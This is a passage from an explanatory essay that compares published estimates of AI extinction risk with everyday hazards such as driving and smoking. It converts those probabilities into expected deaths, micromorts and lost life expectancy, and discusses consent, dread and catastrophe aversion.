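The format of the answer may also affect estimates. The forecasting tournament's organisers gave one group examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for probabilities in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who received the ordinary question. AI Impacts replies that this has happened only once, and that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a reasonable defence of the 5% median, but people whose answers can shift that far because of a few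 examples can't have had a firm probability in mind.

Estimates can differ by a factor of ten depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range for an audience at Harvard, compared with 5% for the researchers who answered nearly the same question in the 2023 survey. People who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already, though small changes to the question and the two years between the surveys may also have contributed to the gap.

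The same caution applies to interviews with insiders. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, covers an interview series in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade Research, which made the series, found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample.

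AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by inviting everyone it can reach who has published at six leading venues, with an invitation that doesn't mention risk. Only about 10% replied in 2024, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. But in the 2023 round, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as the rest, so committed worriers can't explain the result. This also means that the 5% is partly the opinion of people who had hardly considered the question, and publishing on machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on extinction.

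The difference between the mean and the median is largest when a few people give very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. Their median is 5%, but their mean is 16.7%, and the two highest answers account for nearly three-quarters of it. The real answers from 2023 had a similar distribution. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

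The median better describes a typical researcher's estimate. For expected deaths, there is a case for the mean, because multiplying it by the population gives the average of the expected deaths implied by each researcher's estimate. Using the mean this way assumes that the person who said 70% is as likely to be right as the person who said 1%. Either number is defensible if the writer says which it is.

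Medians can also exaggerate change because people's answers tend to cluster at round numbers. Between 2023 and 2024 the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the 2024 question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if a few dozen of the 1,489 had answered a little lower.

A chatbot's answer isn't an independent estimate. Kauk asked 241 language models the general AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys. A writer who cites a chatbot's answer as support for a survey may therefore be counting the survey twice.

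### Estimates from reference classes

A different approach is to start from the record of similar cases. An insurer who knows only a new driver's age can look up the accident rate for drivers of that age, who are the new driver's reference class. Superhuman AI has no obvious reference class, but Freitas-Groff collected several candidates in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. Depending on how he combined them, his estimates of the chance of AI causing extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

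The highest figures come from comparing AI to a new and more capable species. Many large animals died out soon after humans reached their part of the world, and Freitas-Groff's weighted average for this comparison is a 6.7% chance of extinction over fifty years. His average is about 0.005% if AI is instead compared to asteroids, supernovae and other suggested causes of human extinction.

Freitas-Groff also looks at earlier inventions that people might have feared would end humanity. None of them did, so the observed rate is zero, but such a short record doesn't prove that the risk is zero. He uses a standard statistical correction that in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After *n* harmless inventions, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). Seven inventions give 6.25% and 81 give 0.61%, which is close to the range he reports. The result depends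 almost entirely on how many past inventions count as threatening, which he admits is subjective.

Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that the exercise at least shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low number. That seems right, and it is a good reason to ask anyone who offers a base rate for AI why they chose their reference class.

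A chance per year or per century suits some of these risks, such as asteroid impacts, because the Earth is always exposed to them. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the coming century, or about 1 in 12 million per year. Astronomers could reach such a low figure because they have worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids that size, and nobody can yet do anything comparable for AI.

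The first superhuman AI, by contrast, will be built only once, if at all. The risk from building it is more like the risk of an operation, which a patient who recovers does not face again every year. Turning such a risk into a probability by a given date requires the chance that the event happens at all:

chance of catastrophe by 2050 = chance that someone builds the system by 2050 × chance that it then causes a catastrophe by 2050

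With 60% for the first factor and 10% for the second, the result is 6%. Treating this as a steady yearly risk would hide the fact that most of the danger comes in the years just after the system is built. (AI may not be a single event either, since companies keep releasing more capable systems and each release could carry its own risk.)

### Whether the numbers are reliable enough to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a probability can come from past frequencies, a well-tested theory such as orbital mechanics, or judgement. There is no suitable record of past cases and no such theory for AI extinction, so estimates of its probability rest on judgement.

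They also doubt that a good forecasting record helps here. Superforecasters built their records mostly on questions about the next few months or years, where the events were neither very likely nor very unlikely. The usual scoring method squares the error, so a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 0.01% loses about 0.0001 points each time the event fails to happen. A forecast of 50% would lose 0.25. A forecaster could therefore overstate rare dangers a hundredfold for years with little effect on their score.

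Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute Hubinger's 10% estimate, because he thought survival was the more likely outcome. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts in which some said that too little is known to estimate the risk. Three mathematics professors put it at 60–80% before 2050, and others called it low.

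AI Impacts answers that decisions about AI already depend on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. A government that lets companies proceed is betting that the risk is tolerable. The survey answers also show that some people who work in AI are worried, but AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a 10% estimate based on judgement does not deserve the same trust as a road-death rate based on counted deaths. But their argument does not show that the risk is small or rule out every comparison. They favour policies that make sense across a range of possible risks, and a comparison can likewise state what would follow if the risk were 0.4%, 3% or 10%. Cohen did this when he compared nuclear power with cigarettes, using accident estimates from both the regulator and its critics. Using a range doesn't make the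 individual estimates any better, and the true risk may lie outside it, but it lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on a number that nobody can check.

### Using three estimates

The rule is to use low, middle and high estimates of the same event over the same period. For extinction by 2100, the low estimate could be the superforecasters' 0.38% and the middle one the AI experts' 3%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% by 2036 can serve as the high one, since it implies a chance of more than 10% by 2100 too.

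Amodei's 25% can't be the high estimate, because the outcome it refers to may not involve any deaths. We can use the AI Impacts median only if we state how much of that probability we assume is for extinction. The version of the survey question with a 100-year limit fits best, since the general question has no deadline.

The low and middle estimates are from 2022, and AI has changed a lot since then. The institute's 2026 panel did not estimate the probability of extinction, but both it and the 2022 tournament estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. In 2022, the median estimates were about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. The 2026 experts gave 2% or 10%, depending on how fast AI progresses. This comparison is weak evidence because the panels had different members and the new figures are conditional, but it gives no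 reason to think the older extinction estimates are badly out of date.

The writer should choose the three estimates before comparing any of them with driving or smoking. If AI is then more dangerous than driving on the middle and high estimates but less dangerous on the low one, the ranking depends on whether the superforecasters are right, and the writer should report that instead of declaring one hazard more dangerous.

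## Converting a probability of extinction into deaths, yearly risk and lost life expectancy

Suppose someone puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 10%, slightly below Hubinger's estimate. Converting that figure into deaths, yearly risk or lost days of life takes little arithmetic, but most of the conversions need an assumption that forecasters seldom state, such as how the risk is divided among the ten years.

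### Expected deaths

Expected deaths need the least information:

expected deaths = Σ (probability of the outcome × deaths in that outcome)

If extinction is the only outcome that kills anyone, a 10% chance of it among about 8.3 billion people means 0.1 × 8.3 billion = 830 million expected deaths. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026), so ten years at that rate would mean 11.6 million deaths. Tobacco kills 7 million people a year, or 70 million over ten years. The AI risk in the example has about 72 times the expected deaths of the world's roads and 12 times those of tobacco.

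Like the figure for the ferry with a 1% chance of sinking, the AI figure averages two very different outcomes. Calculating the average doesn't settle whether it is the right way to value such a gamble.

### Yearly risk

Extinction kills everyone, so each person's risk equals the probability of the event, apart from those who die of something else first. To express it per year, the simplest assumption is that the hazard rate is constant. If the yearly risk is *h*, the chance of getting through *N* years is (1 − *h*) to the power *N*, and this must equal 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability over the whole period. Solving for *h* gives:

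*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*N*)

A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is a yearly risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), which is 1.05%, or about 10,500 micromorts. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is close enough for most purposes, but division is too inaccurate for large probabilities. A 70% chance over three years is 33% a year by the same formula, but only 23% by division.

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts US road deaths in 2025 at 36,640, down 6.7% from 2024. In a population of 340 million, that is 108 micromorts per person, compared with 115 in 2024. If the rate is constant, the AI risk in the example is 97 times the average American's risk of dying on the road.

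### When the risk falls

A forecaster who says 10% within ten years may not think the risk is the same every year. She may believe that today's AI systems can't kill everyone but that systems built in about five years could. All of the risk then falls in the last five years. The formula with *N* = 5 gives 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or 2.1% (about 21,000 micromorts) in each of those years.

Both forecasters would give 10% in a survey, but they disagree about whether AI or driving is more likely to kill someone this year. The first puts the risk from AI at 97 times the risk from driving. The second puts this year's risk at zero for AI and 108 micromorts for driving, but by year six puts the AI risk at 193 times the driving risk.

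To make a claim about this year, a forecaster therefore needs a distribution over time, which gives the share of the probability that falls in each year. The distribution can be approximate. The yearly risk of driving is about 0.011%, roughly a thousandth of 10%, so AI is the greater danger this year if the forecaster assigns more than about a thousandth of her 10% to this year. Someone who is merely unsure about the timing would probably assign that much, but someone who is confident that current systems can't cause extinction would not. Without a distribution, a writer can still say that the AI risk averages about 1% a year over the decade.

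Radiation scientists have long had to deal with delayed risks. *Estimates of Health Risk from Exposure to Radioactive Pollutants* (Sullivan, Nelson and colleagues, 1981) models a kidney dose received in 1980 as adding no risk of fatal cancer until 1995, and then the same small risk each year for the rest of the person's life. It takes the length of the delay from studies of people exposed to radiation, whereas for AI the delay can only come from the forecaster's estimate.

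The two forecasters also draw different conclusions from surviving the first five years. The first thinks about half the danger has passed and puts the chance of extinction in the remaining five years at 5.1%. The second still puts it at 10%, because she placed all the risk in those later years, so an uneventful 2027 is not evidence against her forecast.

Lifetime odds depend on what happens after the ten years. If the danger then ends, a 20-year-old's lifetime risk stays at 10%. If it continues at 1.05% a year for another fifty years, the chance of extinction over the full sixty years is 47%. The original 10% is compatible with either case, so extending it to a lifetime requires asking the forecaster what they expect after the first ten years.

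### Lost life expectancy

Loss of life expectancy, the unit in which Cohen listed smoking and driving, also depends on a person's age. For a person aged *a*, the loss from a catastrophe that might happen at some time *t* from now is:

loss = ∫ *f*(*t*) × *S*(*t*) × *e*(*a* + *t*) d*t*

This has the same form as the age-by-age sum for driving. The new term, *f*(*t*), is the probability density of the catastrophe happening at time *t*. *S*(*t*) is the chance that the person hasn't died of something else by then, and *e*(*a* + *t*) is the number of years they could otherwise have expected to live.

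A life table supplies the last two terms. The newest American one, *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), follows an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns who face the death rates of 2024 at every age. Of these, 98,950 reach the age of 20, and they live another 5,911,788 years in total, or 59.7 each on average. They live 5,418,013 of those years after turning 25. If a catastrophe killed everyone in the group on their 25th birthday, those who had been alive at 20 would lose an average of 5,418,013 ÷ 98,950 = 54.8 years. This division gives *S* × *e*, because people who die between 20 and 25 are counted in the 98,950 but add nothing to the years lived after 25.

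The rest of the calculation is a sum over ten years. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of extinction in the first year is 1.05%. If extinction came in the middle of that year, a 20-year-old would lose an average of 59.2 years, so the first year contributes 0.0105 × 59.2 = 0.62 years. The tenth year contributes less, 0.0095 × 50.3 = 0.48 years, because the catastrophe may already have happened and the person has less time left. The ten contributions add up to 5.48 years of lost life expectancy, or about 2,000 days.

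The table below gives the results for three ages. The last column applies the same method to ten years of American road risk, assuming everyone faces 108 micromorts a year.

| Age now | Loss if the AI risk is constant (days) | Loss if it all falls in years 6–10 (days) | Loss from ten years of road risk (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,910 | 22 |
| 45 | 1,150 | 1,060 | 12 |
| 75 | 300 | 220 | 3 |

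The timing of the risk matters much less for lost life expectancy than it did for a claim about this year. Moving all of the risk into the second half of the decade reduces the loss by only 5% for a 20-year-old, who would still lose most of her life, and by about a quarter for a 75-year-old, who may die of other causes before then.

According to Cohen's 1991 figures, a lifetime of smoking reduces life expectancy by 2,410 days for men and 1,420 for women. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years reduces it by slightly less than smoking does for a 20-year-old man, and by more for a 20-year-old woman. At 75, the loss from extinction risk is far smaller than either smoking figure. Road accidents reduce life expectancy by 207 days in the 1979 catalogue and would reduce it by about 120 at the 2025 death rate, but those figures cover a whole life from birth, while the AI figures cover one decade.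 The last column of the table is the fairer comparison, and there the AI risk reduces life expectancy about 93 times as much as road accidents do at every age.

The losses for young people are probably too low. Arias and colleagues' table assumes that the death rates of 2024 will last for the whole of a person's life. If medicine improves, a 20-year-old has more than 59.7 years to lose. (The road figures would rise with them, so the ratio would hardly change.)

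### Competing causes of death

A person who dies of a heart attack in year three can't die in an AI catastrophe in year eight. Statisticians call other dangers, such as heart attacks, competing causes, and the term *S*(*t*) accounts for them. Sullivan and colleagues' program accounted for them by tracking 100,000 newborns to the age of 110 and subtracting each year's deaths from other causes. It calculated how many people the radiation killed, how many years each victim lost on average, and how far life expectancy fell for the whole group. The last figure is the product of the first two divided by 100,000.

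A 10% risk of extinction from AI over a decade, at a constant rate, means an expected 9,960 deaths in the catastrophe among 100,000 people aged 20, with an average loss of 55 years of life per death. Among 100,000 people aged 75, it means about 8,350 deaths, with an average loss of 9.7 years. The number of deaths is lower for the older group because over a third of them would die of other causes within the decade, many before the catastrophe.

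So the possibility of dying from something else first makes little difference to a person's chance of dying in the catastrophe, even at age 75. The young and the old differ in the table mostly because the young have more years left to lose.

The life table also lets us compare AI risk with all other causes of death combined. An average 20-year-old American has a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, so a yearly AI risk of 1.05% would be about 15 times as large. At 45 it would be nearly four times as large. At 75, when the chance of dying within a year is 2.8%, it would be well under half as large. An old person could therefore accept the 10% estimate and still reasonably say that AI isn't the main threat to their life.

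### A low estimate reverses the ranking

In 2022, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over those 78 years, that is an annual risk of 1 − 0.9962^(1/78), or 49 micromorts. The average American's annual risk of dying in a road crash is more than twice as high.

AI risk is also lower than road risk when measured in lost life expectancy or deaths. A 20-year-old would lose about 34 days of life expectancy to AI at that rate, and 75 days to road accidents. Worldwide, a 0.38% chance of extinction in a population of 8.3 billion equals 32 million expected deaths, compared with 90 million road deaths over 78 years at the current rate. The AI experts' estimate of 3%, however, equals 390 micromorts a year, which is 3.6 times the risk from driving.

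This comparison also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the century. If the superforecasters' whole 0.38% fell in a single decade, such as the 2040s, the risk would be about 380 micromorts a year in that decade, and AI would be the greater danger during those years.

### The break-even probability

Someone who can't choose between 0.38% and 10% can instead ask how high the probability of extinction has to be for AI to match driving. If driving carries a yearly risk *d*, the two are equal over *N* years when:

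*P* = 1 − (1 − *d*)^*N*

For small risks, this is approximately *N* × *d*. At 12 road deaths per 100,000 people a year, roughly the American rate in 2023, the risk of death from AI equals that from driving if the chance of extinction is 0.12% per decade. With the lower death toll of 2025, the break-even chance is 0.11%, or about 1 in 930. The table gives the break-even chance for other hazards. The smoking row uses Wilson's estimate of one micromort per 1.4 cigarettes.

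| Everyday hazard | Micromorts per year | Break-even chance of extinction within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| American roads, per resident | 108 | 0.11% |
| World's roads, per person | 140 | 0.14% |
| Tobacco worldwide, averaged over everyone | 840 | 0.84% |
| Smoking a pack a day, per smoker | 5,200 | 5.1% |

An extinction estimate and the road risk it is compared with must cover the same period. The tournament forecasts cover 78 years, over which the break-even with American roads is 0.84%. That lies between the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Comparing the 0.38% with the ten-year break-even of 0.11% would wrongly make AI look more dangerous than driving.

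The choice of unit also affects the comparison, at least for smoking. In micromorts, smoking a pack a day matches a 5.1% chance of extinction within ten years. In life expectancy, a lifetime of smoking reduces a man's by as much as a 12% chance would at age 20. The second figure is higher because it includes all the years of life he loses to smoking, while the first covers only ten years of smoking.

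The break-even also depends on where people drive. In NHTSA's state estimates for 2025, Massachusetts had 0.57 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles and New Mexico had 1.59. For someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, those rates equal 57 and 159 micromorts a year, which put the break-even at 0.06% and 0.16% per decade. That difference is small compared with the disagreement about AI risk.

A break-even is useful because nobody can estimate the risk precisely. A reader only has to decide whether it is above about 1 in 900, not whether it is 3% or 10%. Most published estimates of extinction within a decade or so are far above that threshold. The break-even helps less if the reader thinks the risk is tiny, because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any forecaster can tell 0.05% from 0.2%, and an error of that size would reverse the ranking.

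### Catastrophes that kill only some people

If a catastrophe kills a share *s* of humanity, the average person's risk of dying in it is its probability times *s*. To match an everyday hazard with a yearly death risk of *d*, the catastrophe's probability over *N* years must therefore be roughly *N* × *d* ÷ *s*. A catastrophe that kills half of humanity matches the risk of dying on American roads if its probability is about 0.22% per decade, and one that kills a tenth matches it at about 1.1%. Estimates of existential catastrophe need the same adjustment, using the share of people who would die.

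A comparison that uses only the probability of extinction leaves out lesser catastrophes. How much this matters depends on the forecast. Suppose someone gives extinction a 0.1% chance and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity a 5% chance. The expected deaths are 8.3 million from extinction and 41.5 million from the lesser catastrophe, so counting extinction alone would omit five-sixths of the total. For someone who puts extinction at 10%, including the same lesser catastrophe would raise expected deaths by only 5%.

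Partial catastrophes could even undo the superforecasters' reversal. Their median for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was about 2%, and this includes their 0.38% for extinction. That leaves about 1.6% for catastrophes with some survivors. If each of those killed only a tenth of humanity, the average person's total risk would be 0.38% + 0.1 × 1.62% = 0.54%, which is still below the 0.84% break-even with driving. If they killed more than about 28% of people on average, AI would be more dangerous than driving on the superforecasters' own numbers. (Subtracting one group median from another is only approximate, since the same person needn't have given both.)

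The 2026 panel's medians for the same event were 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Depending on how many people die, 2% equals between 27 and 270 micromorts a year from now to 2100, and 10% equals between 140 and 1,400. AI is therefore more dangerous than American roads under rapid progress, whatever the death toll. Under slow progress, it is more dangerous only if the catastrophe kills more than about 40% of humanity.

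These figures are averages over the whole world. Extinction would kill everyone, but a partial catastrophe could kill most people in one country and few in another, so a particular person's risk may be far from the average.

### Asteroids as a precedent

Astronomers made the same conversion for asteroid impacts decades before anyone did it for AI. Chapman and Morrison's *Risk to Civilization* reports that some participants in a 1981 NASA workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, tentatively put the yearly chance of an impact destroying civilisation at 1 in 100,000, within a range of 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10 million. Chapman and Morrison took 1 in 100,000 as a person's yearly risk of death, and noted that it was 5,000 times the risk from the industrial solvent TCE at the US Environmental Protection Agency's limit.

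That step treats the end of civilisation as certain death for everyone, which is the same mistake as entering a probability of existential catastrophe as a probability of extinction. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, were more careful. They defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, and worked out its probability in stages:

1. Craters on the Moon show how often objects of each size arrive.
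2. Climate models show how large an impact must be to throw up enough dust to cool the Earth by a few degrees for many months, which would ruin harvests and cause mass starvation. Their central estimate was an explosion of 500,000 megatons.
3. According to the crater record, impacts of at least that size happen about once every 500,000 years.

A person's yearly risk is then at least 0.25 ÷ 500,000, or 1 in 2 million, which is half a micromort. This is one-twentieth of the earlier figure of 10 micromorts. The lower frequency accounts for a factor of five, and the assumption that three-quarters of people might survive accounts for a factor of four. The new figure was still very uncertain, because the impact size needed for a catastrophe could be ten times larger or smaller than the central estimate. Chapman and Morrison brought the argument to a wider audience in *Nature* in 1994.

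In *Beware bolts from the blue*, a newspaper article on Morrison and colleagues' figures, Ball pointed out that there was no authenticated record of a meteorite ever killing anyone. He explained that most of the danger comes from very large impacts. The figures support this. An explosion like the one that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908 happens every few centuries and would kill about 14,000 people on average, or around 50 a year if the interval is 300 years. Global catastrophes would average at least 2,750 deaths a year at the 1993 population, although almost every year has none.

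This arithmetic suits asteroids better than AI. The frequency of impacts comes from a physical record covering about 3 billion years, and Morrison and colleagues could treat impacts as random in time, so a constant hazard rate is reasonable. Estimates of both the frequency and the timing of an AI catastrophe are judgements.

The risk from asteroids has since fallen sharply, at least on paper. By 2004, astronomers had found well over half of the estimated 1,100 near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, according to Chapman (2004), in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*. They have now found about 95%, and ÓhÉigeartaigh's figure for an impact of that size is 1 in 120,000 over the coming century. Even if every such impact killed a quarter of humanity, a person's risk would be about 0.02 micromorts a year, less than a twentieth of the 1993 estimate. (The comparison is slightly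 unfair, because the 1993 figure also covered comets.)

The estimate changed because most of the asteroids have now been found, not because any of them changed course. The old figure was an average over undiscovered objects, and the new one uses the actual orbits of most of them. If one of the newly found asteroids had been heading for the Earth, the same survey would have greatly raised everyone's estimated risk. Better knowledge of how AI systems behave could change p(doom) by as much, in either direction.

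## Checking what equal death figures leave out

In a 1987 article, Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, described two hazards. Hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country. Hazard B has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out its neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. Its expected deaths are 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 over the decade, or 50 a year, the same as for hazard A. Sandman judged A probably acceptable and B certainly unacceptable. He repeats the example in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016).

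Many people would agree with him, but the example changes two things at once. The deaths from B happen together, and they all fall on the same 5,000 people. Each of them runs a risk of about 10,000 micromorts a year, compared with 0.15 for each resident under hazard A if the country is the United States. The people living near B would have good reason to object even if it killed them one at a time. A fairer test of whether dying together matters would compare B with a hazard that kills 50 people in that same neighbourhood every year. The risk of extinction falls on everyone on Earth, so it isn't concentrated on a small group as the risk from B is.

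An AI catastrophe also differs from driving and smoking in who chooses the risk, who can control it, who benefits, whether anyone can recover afterwards, and whether future generations will exist. A difference is a reason to judge the risk differently if it changes what happens to people or what others may do to them without their consent. Other differences only predict how worried people will be. Sandman uses "outrage" to mean whatever upsets people about a risk apart from its size. His list of causes includes both kinds of difference, such as unfairness, which is a reason to judge a risk differently, and memorability, which only predicts worry.

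### What people seem to accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk society accepts. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between benefits and deaths by trial and error, so that the balance could be inferred from accident records. He estimated the risk of death from several activities and their value in dollars, and plotted one against the other. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones, and acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit.

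The factor of 1,000 rests on very little data. In *Revealed Preferences* (1975), Otway and J. J. Cohen (not the Cohen of the risk catalogue) repeated the analysis with Starr's own numbers. The curve for involuntary risks had four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had placed the last point arbitrarily because he assigned no benefit to natural hazards. When Otway and Cohen fitted curves by computer, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves crossed, so the ratio between them is not fixed.

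The estimates of benefit also depended heavily on the method used. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. He attached caveats to his results, but Otway and Cohen complained that people often cited the figures without them.

Starr counted motor vehicles as an involuntary risk. This is the most awkward detail for a comparison with AI, because people who contrast AI with driving usually say that drivers choose their risk. Starr's classification has some merit, since few Americans could get to work without using a road.

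His method also can't distinguish risks people approve of from risks they merely put up with. Starr noticed that as more Americans drove, the risk of driving fell to near the risk of dying from disease, and he thought this probably showed society's true judgement. But disposable income grew about fourfold while car use grew about sevenfold, and Otway and Cohen suggest that driving spread simply because more people could afford a car.

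In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants rated the risks and others the benefits, and all of them said how much safer or riskier each item would have to be for its risk to be just acceptable. They then rated every item on nine seven-point scales, such as how voluntary the risk is, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

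Ratings on many of the nine scales rose and fell together, and a statistical analysis reduced the scales to two factors. "Dread risk" covers hazards that people fear at a gut level and that are likely to be catastrophic and fatal. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. In Slovic's later work, dread also included lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits. These surveys supported Starr's idea that people tolerate more risk from more useful activities, but they found that voluntariness was only one of several characteristics that mattered.

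*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013, but excluded eight who had not read the instructions. Participants gave the item they considered least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. Motor vehicles averaged 50, smoking 56, nuclear power 64 and handguns 77, although cars kill far more people than nuclear power does. The order of the 30 items had hardly changed in 35 years. Dread had become more influential, and whether a risk was involuntary and uncontrollable now contributed more to dread.

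An AI catastrophe would presumably score near the top on both factors, since it would be new, poorly understood, involuntary and fatal to many people at once. The most similar hazard on the 1978 list is nuclear power, which scored at or near the bad end of nearly every scale. But a high dread score only predicts that people will call a hazard risky, and they may be wrong. Some of the ratings concern facts about the hazard, such as how many people it could kill at once, and those facts can matter for reasons unrelated to dread.

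### Consent, control and benefit

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, while the heads of AI companies have asked almost none of the people whose lives they may be risking. This lack of consent is a reason to judge AI differently from driving. Someone who takes a risk for herself has decided it is worth it, and other people can't make that decision for her just because the risk is small.

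AI risk differs from driving and smoking only in the degree of consent, since those hazards also endanger people who didn't choose them, such as children driven to school and bar staff who breathed their customers' smoke. AI companies can't get each person's consent as a surgeon does, because no large project could go ahead if everyone had a veto. Häggström accepts this, and asks instead for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Consent therefore matters for who should decide and how, but it doesn't change how many people would die.

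Control affects the size of the risk. A sober, careful driver faces a lower risk than average on the roads, but personal care would not protect anyone from extinction. Feeling less in control does not necessarily mean being at greater risk, though. A passenger can do nothing about an aircraft, yet flying is much safer than driving.

A lack of control can also reduce concern. Sandman thinks many people don't worry about extinction because they believe nothing can be done about it. But *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 92% of Americans said humanity could take steps to reduce the risk at least slightly. In another of its surveys, participants rated governments' ability to reduce the risk at 5.8 out of 7 and typical citizens' ability at only 3.0. Policy should depend on whether anybody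 can reduce the risk and at what cost.

Who benefits is another reason to judge equal risks differently. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, compares two people who live beside a polluting plant. A middle-aged worker moved there for the cheap housing and short commute. A child lives there because her parents couldn't afford to leave when the plant opened. Both have the same risk of cancer, but only the worker gets anything in return. Fischhoff proposes that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Cost-benefit analysis usually requires only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

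Driving may not meet Fischhoff's demanding standard, because cars also kill people who have never owned one. Smoking comes closer because the smoker gets the pleasure and most of the harm. AI companies and their customers get most of the benefits of AI today, but extinction would also kill people who had never used it, and no one could compensate them. People who expect AI to cure diseases would reply that nearly everyone stands to gain.

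### Deaths that happen together

Researchers have to hold expected deaths constant to test whether people object to deaths happening together. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define one risk as more catastrophic than another if its possible death tolls are more spread out around the same average. Someone who prefers the less catastrophic risk is catastrophe averse, and someone who prefers the more catastrophic one is catastrophe accepting.

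Two options can have the same expected deaths but different chances of killing everyone involved. Suppose the American president and vice-president need to reach the same ceremony, and every flight has a 1% chance of crashing. If they fly together, there is a 1% chance that both die. If they fly separately, there is a 1.98% chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01% chance that both do. The expected deaths are 0.02 either way, but they fly separately because the country needs at least one of them alive.

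The economist Thomas Schelling reached the opposite conclusion for a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which has a fatal defect. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying, however the family divides itself among the planes. If they all fly separately, one will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that nobody dies and a 25% chance that all four die, leaving none of them to grieve. So whether it is worse for people to die together depends on how their deaths affect the survivors.

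Surveys offer little evidence that the public wants disasters to be given extra weight. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In an experiment by Fischhoff, at least 70% of participants preferred a gamble that would kill either many people or nobody to the certain death of a smaller number.

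The wording of the question can reverse the preference. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78% rejected 400 certain deaths in favour of a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When the same outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, now worded as saving 200 people.

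These results count against Sandman's verdict if it is about deaths happening together, but not if it is about concentrating risk on one neighbourhood. They are weaker evidence about AI because the choices were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and few participants can have had much practice at making life-and-death decisions.

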